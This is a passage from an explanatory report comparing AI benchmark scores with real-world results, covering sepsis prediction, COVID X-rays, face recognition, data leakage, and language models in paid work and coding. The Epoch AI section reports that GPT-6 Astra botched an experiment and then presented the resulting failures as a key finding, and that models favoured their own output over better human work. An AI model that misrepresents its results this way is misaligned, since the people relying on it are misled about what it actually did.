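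The comparison between public and private benchmarks is weaker still, because 56 were public and only four were private. Suppose only a fifth of all private benchmarks were saturated, compared with nearly half of the public ones. A random sample of four would still include at least one saturated benchmark 59% of the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a real benefit. The study also assessed each benchmark at only one point in time, so it can't show how quickly either kind became saturated. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated than newer ones, but that trend was not statistically significant.

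Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. If five models can answer 95% of a secret test without having seen the answers, the test is saturated but its scores are unbiased. When two of five models have trained on a public test's answers, their scores may rise above the others', making the test look less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues are right that secrecy won't keep a benchmark useful forever, but their result doesn't show that secrecy fails to prevent leaks. A better experiment would give the same models matched public and private questions, as the GSM1k team did with its new arithmetic problems.

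Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent selective reporting, since a company can test 27 versions on it as easily as on a public one. Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder for outsiders to find.

### Audit trails

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what its builders did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers would also report a score for that part alone.

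In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its five-month-old recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after its audit found about 30% of the public tasks broken. By then, the best published score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI published the overall findings of this audit and its earlier one of SWE-bench Verified, but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders could not recalculate old scores to exclude the broken tasks.

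Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its own "Expert-SWE (Internal)" test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had built or checked the test. A company could publish an audit summary without releasing the questions, though readers would still have to trust the summary.

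A record of the benchmark's faults would not show how many models a company had tried. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to a stated number of versions at a time, such as three. Readers who know the number of versions and the standard error can work out how much luck to expect in the best score. Subtracting that amount, e(N) × σ, would correct too much when the versions really differ, but if every score were published, readers could estimate how much of the spread reflects real differences.

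## Prediction systems in hospitals and face recognition

Leaderboard scores are hard to check against results from actual use, because few users record how often a model was right. Hospitals keep such records, so researchers can compare a vendor's performance figure for a prediction system with its results for real patients and, where the two differ, often find out why.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

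Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 3, and three patients without it score 5, 4 and 1. The 8 is higher than all three, but the 3 is higher only than the 1, so the model ranks four of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

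*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.63 for the model over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified just 183 whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

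Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh thought Epic's definition was a poor match for what hospitals need, though he did not think the company had made a mistake in its analysis.

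An alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied only which of its scores they counted. They dated clinical suspicion from the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores counted | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
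|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians placed such an order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor was already treating the infection. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

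Leakage explains only part of the drop, because less is also known about a patient early in a stay. The team also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. This suggests that more than half of Epic's loss came from having to predict earlier with less information. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model helped patients. That is possible even with a poor AUC, since an alert can also speed up treatment for a patient whom someone already suspects of having sepsis.

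### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. The company told researchers that the new version's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 from 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. These results were close to or above the company's range. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. When the team counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90.

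Most alerts were still false. If a model flags a share s of the patients with sepsis and a share f of the others, and a share d of all patients have sepsis, then

share of flagged patients who have sepsis = sd / (sd + f(1 − d))

In Michigan, 4.1% of patients had sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of those cases, the model also flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, which means 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. A higher AUC doesn't guarantee a higher percentage. The Cleveland hospital had the highest AUC, 0.92, and 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. In Oregon, the AUC was 0.85 but the percentage was 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there as in Cleveland.

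Some features of the study favour the model. All four health systems had tuned it to their own patients. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so the team left out patients who already had sepsis by then. In Michigan, these patients were 30% of all cases. The alerts were also live, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. The team found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

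The scoring method matters even more than these choices. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version in three Boston-area hospitals, without local tuning and without showing clinicians the alerts. They first used a single score for each patient, as most studies do. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for the others. The AUC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. They then tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

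The first method discards false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to stay only a few hours, which left little time for a false alarm. A nurse who must respond to each alert as it comes would learn more from the second method. But the second method is also sensitive to the chosen time window, and a version of it gave AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 in the four-site study. Local tuning may account for some of the difference.

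Changing the scoring method cannot fix a badly timed label. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patients met a standard definition of sepsis. A model could predict several hours ahead that a patient will meet that definition and still be too late to help.

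### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way to see what they learned. Their 408 X-rays of infected patients came from journal articles and websites, and their 112,120 X-rays of other people came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis, without learning to recognise the disease. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, describes this as worst-case confounding.

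The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out pictures from their own sources. DeGrave and colleagues then tested them on a second collection, from hospitals in one region of Spain, and also trained networks on the Spanish pictures and tested them on the first collection. The AUC on the unfamiliar pictures fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

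The researchers looked for the cues by editing the X-rays. Each X-ray carries a small letter marking the patient's left or right side, and the letter's style differed between the sources. When the researchers replaced the letter on one healthy patient's X-ray with the letter from an infected patient's, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where they tended to be in infected patients' X-rays, also raised the estimate. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

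The visibility of the disease does not fully explain the drop. The journal pictures probably showed unusually clear cases, whereas many of the Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, but the gap remained when the team counted only those Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Simpler networks did no better.

Testing at another hospital may also miss shortcuts. The networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both, a network that detects sex will do better than chance at both without detecting disease. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment, can also act as shortcuts.

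These networks probably did little direct harm. DeGrave thought their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. A later comparison, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, found that the models it tested performed about as well as radiologists, as far as the two could be compared. Both did worse than the laboratory test, and the models had great difficulty with patients who also had other illnesses.

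### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can also fail in use even when its model is accurate. Google developed a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. In earlier tests it had matched specialists, with more than 90% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it identified as diseased) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes it identified as healthy). *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is an observational study of how nurses used it in 11 clinics in Thailand.

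The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs from the first months as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken, and nurses were working through long queues. Some rejected photographs had only slight blurring or a dark corner, and a nurse could see disease in a few of them. The protocol nevertheless required those patients to see a specialist, which could mean a day off work and a long journey. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because the clinics had to upload every picture.

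The error was to treat accuracy on gradable photographs as the accuracy of a screening service. If a network correctly reads 95% of the photographs it accepts but rejects 21%, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of the photographs that nurses take. The rejections do not show that the network misread the photographs it accepted, and rejecting a blurred picture may even be the safe choice.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the network itself in a prospective study of more than 7,000 patients at nine Thai clinics. For disease severe enough to threaten sight, it had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%, close to its earlier results. Specialists who reviewed the same patients' photographs had a sensitivity of 85% and about the same specificity.

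### Predicting cost in place of illness

Some systems score well because the test measures the wrong thing. American hospitals and insurers have used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large hospital. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care in the following year.

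Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the software worked well for both groups as a predictor of cost. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

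The researchers could see the problem because they had medical records and could compare the scores with patients' health. The bias came mostly from the choice of what to predict. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the disparity in illness by 84%.

### Error rates by skin type and sex

A system can score well on average while doing badly on a group that makes up little of the test. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Two public collections of faces consisted mostly of people with lighter skin, about 80% in IJB-A and about 86% in Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

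Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test about a year later, in *Actionable Auditing*. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

| Program | All faces, first test | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 0.8 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 0.3 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

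Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new test but only 4.4% of IJB-A. Errors on this group accounted for 7.4 points of IBM's overall error rate of 12.1%. The same error rate on this group would have added only 1.5 points with IJB-A's proportions, and a buyer could easily have overlooked it.

The vendors' improvement shows that the task was feasible for darker-skinned women's faces. The gain may be smaller on other photographs, because the second test reused the pictures from the first. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women in the second.

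In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs, mostly from visa, border and police records. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. For many algorithms, false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. In high-quality photographs, they were most common for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. False negatives, in which an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, varied much less between groups.

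The most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller differences between groups, and NIST found no detectable difference in false positives for some search systems. A single statement about how biased face recognition is would therefore be wrong for many products. NIST has continued to test new algorithms and publish their error rates by group. How much an error matters also depends on how the system is used. A false negative may only make a traveller show a passport again, whereas a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

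### Leakage across the sciences

Researchers who use machine learning to study other subjects make similar mistakes. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) examined recent papers on predicting civil wars, 12 of which had published their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that newer methods, such as combinations of many decision trees, clearly outperformed logistic regression, an older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors only in those four, and every error was a form of data leakage, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use.

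Three of the errors came from filling in missing data. If a country's income is missing from the test data, a program that fills it in using all the data, including which countries went to war, may give a country that went to war an income typical of countries at war. The filled-in income then reveals the answer. In one of the papers, more than 95% of the values in the test data had been missing. Two later papers reused its filled-in data, so their apparent confirmation of its result was not independent. The fourth paper predicted civil war partly from other researchers' lists of civil wars.

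When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the newer methods did no better than logistic regression in three papers. In the fourth, the newer methods' lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.015. The errors were visible only in the code, not in the papers themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews from eight other fields. One found faults in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, another in 21 of 24 in medicine, and a third in all 62 in radiology. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* reports that the radiology review, by Roberts and colleagues, covered COVID-19 imaging and concluded that none of the models was robust enough for routine use. These counts include faults other than leakage, such as small or biased datasets, and a paper with a fault may still reach the right conclusion. In the updated 2023 version of their paper,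 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields.

The sepsis model's use of antibiotics to predict sepsis is the same kind of error as predicting wars from a list of wars. In both cases the input gives away the answer, and testing on held-out items that contain the same clue does not reveal the error.

### Results that held up, and how typical the failures are

Breast screening has produced some of the best evidence that a program's good test results can carry over to practice. In 2019, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared a commercial program, Transpara, with 101 radiologists on mammograms from earlier studies. The program's AUC was 0.84 and the radiologists' average was 0.81. A Swedish trial called MASAI then randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which Transpara marked suspicious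 areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

The trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it. False positives did not rise significantly, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The team therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the program did not make screening worse. The trial tested radiologists working with the program, so it doesn't directly confirm the AUC of 0.84, but its results are more useful to a hospital.

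Famous failures are a biased sample of medical AI, because researchers have more reason to investigate a product they distrust and a large gap attracts more attention than a small one. A fairer sample would include every outside test of one company's products. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, searched for all published outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Their review includes the first version of the sepsis model but not the second.

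| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death within the period set for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |

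All six models did worse in outside tests, but three lost no more than 0.03. The sepsis model had one of the largest drops, so it is a poor guide to how much a typical product loses.

Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in the patients in the outside tests. The end-of-life model had an AUC of 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but only 0.73 and 0.71 in two much smaller studies of cancer patients. Ranking people by their risk of dying is harder when all of them are seriously ill. Results also differ widely between hospitals. In one study, the first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so even an accurate average would have misled some of them.

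This sample also has a selection problem because it leaves out unpublished tests and models that nobody outside the company tested. The civil-war papers are a more complete sample of a much smaller field. Kapoor and Narayanan found serious errors in a third of those with full code and data. That figure is a minimum because they mostly did not rerun the papers in which they had noticed nothing wrong.

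## Language models in paid work and everyday use

Most uses of language models leave no records like a hospital's, so researchers have to check benchmark scores by giving models real tasks and asking the people who normally judge such work to judge the results. Models mostly do worse on these tasks than their benchmark scores suggest, because real tasks have unwritten requirements, clients care about qualities that automatic tests don't check, and people often get worse results from a model than it can produce.

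### Work to an employer's standard

In October 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested whether six models could do its own work. The 11 tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. It made one attempt at each task without human help. Each result's score was the percentage of the requirements for an employee's work that it met.

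*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that requires judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information, while a human designer drew a simple one. A FrontierMath problem states every requirement for the answer, but a designer has to work out many of the requirements from examples.

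In November, Epoch AI published results for six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to check their own output would probably not have helped much.

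The 17-point difference is less certain than it looks because the test has only 11 tasks. If a model's score on a single task typically varies by 20 points, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 8.5 points. Some difference is still to be expected, because models with similar totals on an index can have different strengths. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra is 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but 3 points behind it on software engineering.

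The ranking also depends on which work is tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. Epoch AI's result is therefore a good guide for a research group with similar work, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general.

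Epoch AI's way of choosing tasks also lowers the scores. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will always fail at most of the remaining tasks. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore doesn't mean models can do none of Epoch AI's work.

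### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The maintainers of an open-source software project decide whether to merge proposed changes into its official code. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' decisions with the results of SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, which can reject good code and accept bad code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

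The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would count as reaching 50% of the human level. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

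Some of the rejected changes contained bugs or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests of behaviour would catch the bugs but not the poor style, which matters because maintainers have to read and alter the code for years. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

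METR made the test easier for the models by telling the maintainers not to demand new tests with each change, although projects normally do. But it also gave the models only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suspects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. It counted every change that failed the automatic tests as unacceptable. When the maintainers checked 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work, and correcting for this made little difference.

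METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is weak. Its standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, has built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's change, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing FrontierCode*. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading in that version combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions.

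Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model. This suggests that even recent models often fall short of a maintainer's standard on the benchmark's tasks. The figure can't be compared directly with METR's because the tasks differ. Nor should it be measured against a human score of 100%, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes. Outsiders may also find the benchmark hard to assess. Epoch AI reviewed version 1.1, and its verdict was "Not enough info".

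### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests models on complete freelance projects. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the model's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this standard as the quality a paying client would accept.

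When the index came out, the best automation rate was 2.5%. About eight months later, in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 reached about 16%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Even the best model still failed on about five projects in six.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two other benchmarks of paid work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is, so a model could score highly on all three without being able to take over a profession.

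AA-Briefcase, a newer test from Artificial Analysis, gives models thousands of messy files and competing demands from colleagues. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met a higher share of the criteria than any other model, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

Practice on public tests can also inflate scores for office work. GDPval is a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-written data, extended GDPval with tasks it keeps private. The table gives five models' scores in per cent.

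| Model | Public version | Mercor's private extension | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five models on the public version and the highest on the private one. This could have happened because developers trained on material resembling the public tasks. The private tasks may also be harder, which would lower every score, and they may happen to suit Fable 5. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are no longer reliable, but if the private tasks are closer to the actual work, a buyer who relied on the public scores would have ranked the best of these five models last.

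Results also depend on how good the work has to be. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that rated models' work on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. In late 2025, models reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching a 9 never exceeded 50% for tasks of any length. A success rate for "office work" therefore means little without the standard the work had to meet.

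### Developers who expected to be faster

A model's work can be useful even if a person has to correct it. Whether this saves time depends partly on the person. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of this question. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed on each task. When they were, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI models.

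Becker and colleagues found that the developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119, while the developer thought it had taken about 80.

A simple model shows how capable tools can slow down an expert. Suppose a developer needs h minutes to do a task by hand and c minutes to instruct the model and check its work. If the chance that the result is usable is p, and the developer does the task by hand whenever it isn't, then

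expected time with AI = c + (1 − p)h

AI saves time only if the model's chance of success is greater than the time it takes to get and check its version, divided by the time the person would need without it. If getting and checking the model's version takes 15 minutes, a newcomer who would need 60 minutes for the task saves time when the model succeeds more than 25% of the time. An expert who would need 20 minutes saves time only when it succeeds more than 75% of the time. The developers in METR's trial, whom AI slowed down, knew their projects very well and were more like the expert. METR adds that its comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since the best models of early 2025 often passed tests with code that a maintainer would not accept.

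The trial is now out of date because the tools and how people use them have changed a great deal. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

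METR considers these data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI cuts the time by 40% on half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference on the rest, the average saving is 20%, assuming all the tasks are equally long. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, the experiment will find an average saving of only about 13%. The estimates are therefore probably too low, but nobody can say by how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that posts reporting an 18% productivity gain misread the study.

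*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps, even though those in the first trial badly misjudged its overall effect. Because of that misjudgement, developers' refusal to work without AI is weak evidence of how much time it saves them, though it does show that they value it.

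### Medical advice that people couldn't use

A model's knowledge can also fail to reach the user in a conversation. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford describe a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a medical situation, then had to name a condition that might explain it and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

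When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, and they didn't always adopt a correct suggestion when it appeared among several others. If a model names the right condition in two-thirds of conversations, for instance, and people choose it in half of those, only a third of people end up with the right answer. Exam questions miss both problems because they supply all the relevant facts and test only the model's own reply. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it did better than the real participants,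 so simulated conversations would also have overstated the models' usefulness.

The participants were acting out written cases, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take more care over the answer. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asks better questions might lose less information. A higher score on medical exams would not show that it does, so a developer would have to repeat the trial with people.

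### Progress that forecasters missed

The evidence so far suggests that benchmark scores make models look more useful than they are, but this does not mean that people have generally expected too much of AI. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

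Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Corrections to the benchmark explain only part of that miss. Even if models had scored zero on the 42% of problems with errors, a score of 94% on the rest would have given them about 55% overall. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Revenue doesn't depend on leaked questions or faulty answer keys, though customers can overestimate what a product does for them, as the developers in METR's study did.

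Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts in a survey with the best results at the end of that year. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. They also underestimated progress on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where they expected 60% and the corrected result was 72.6%.

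AI progress in 2026 surprised even people who follow it closely. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog, published predictions for the year in mid-January. By early March, its prediction about the length of software tasks that models could complete already looked too cautious. The blog had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, and within months judged that prediction wrong too, though the case proved more ambiguous on a closer look.

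### Conjectures that nobody had proved

Mathematics provides some of the strongest evidence of what models can do. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic posted a computer-checked proof, credited to a Claude model, that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 quantum-computing conjecture by its third day of work. OpenAI's AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, runs to 1,147 pages in written form. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026).

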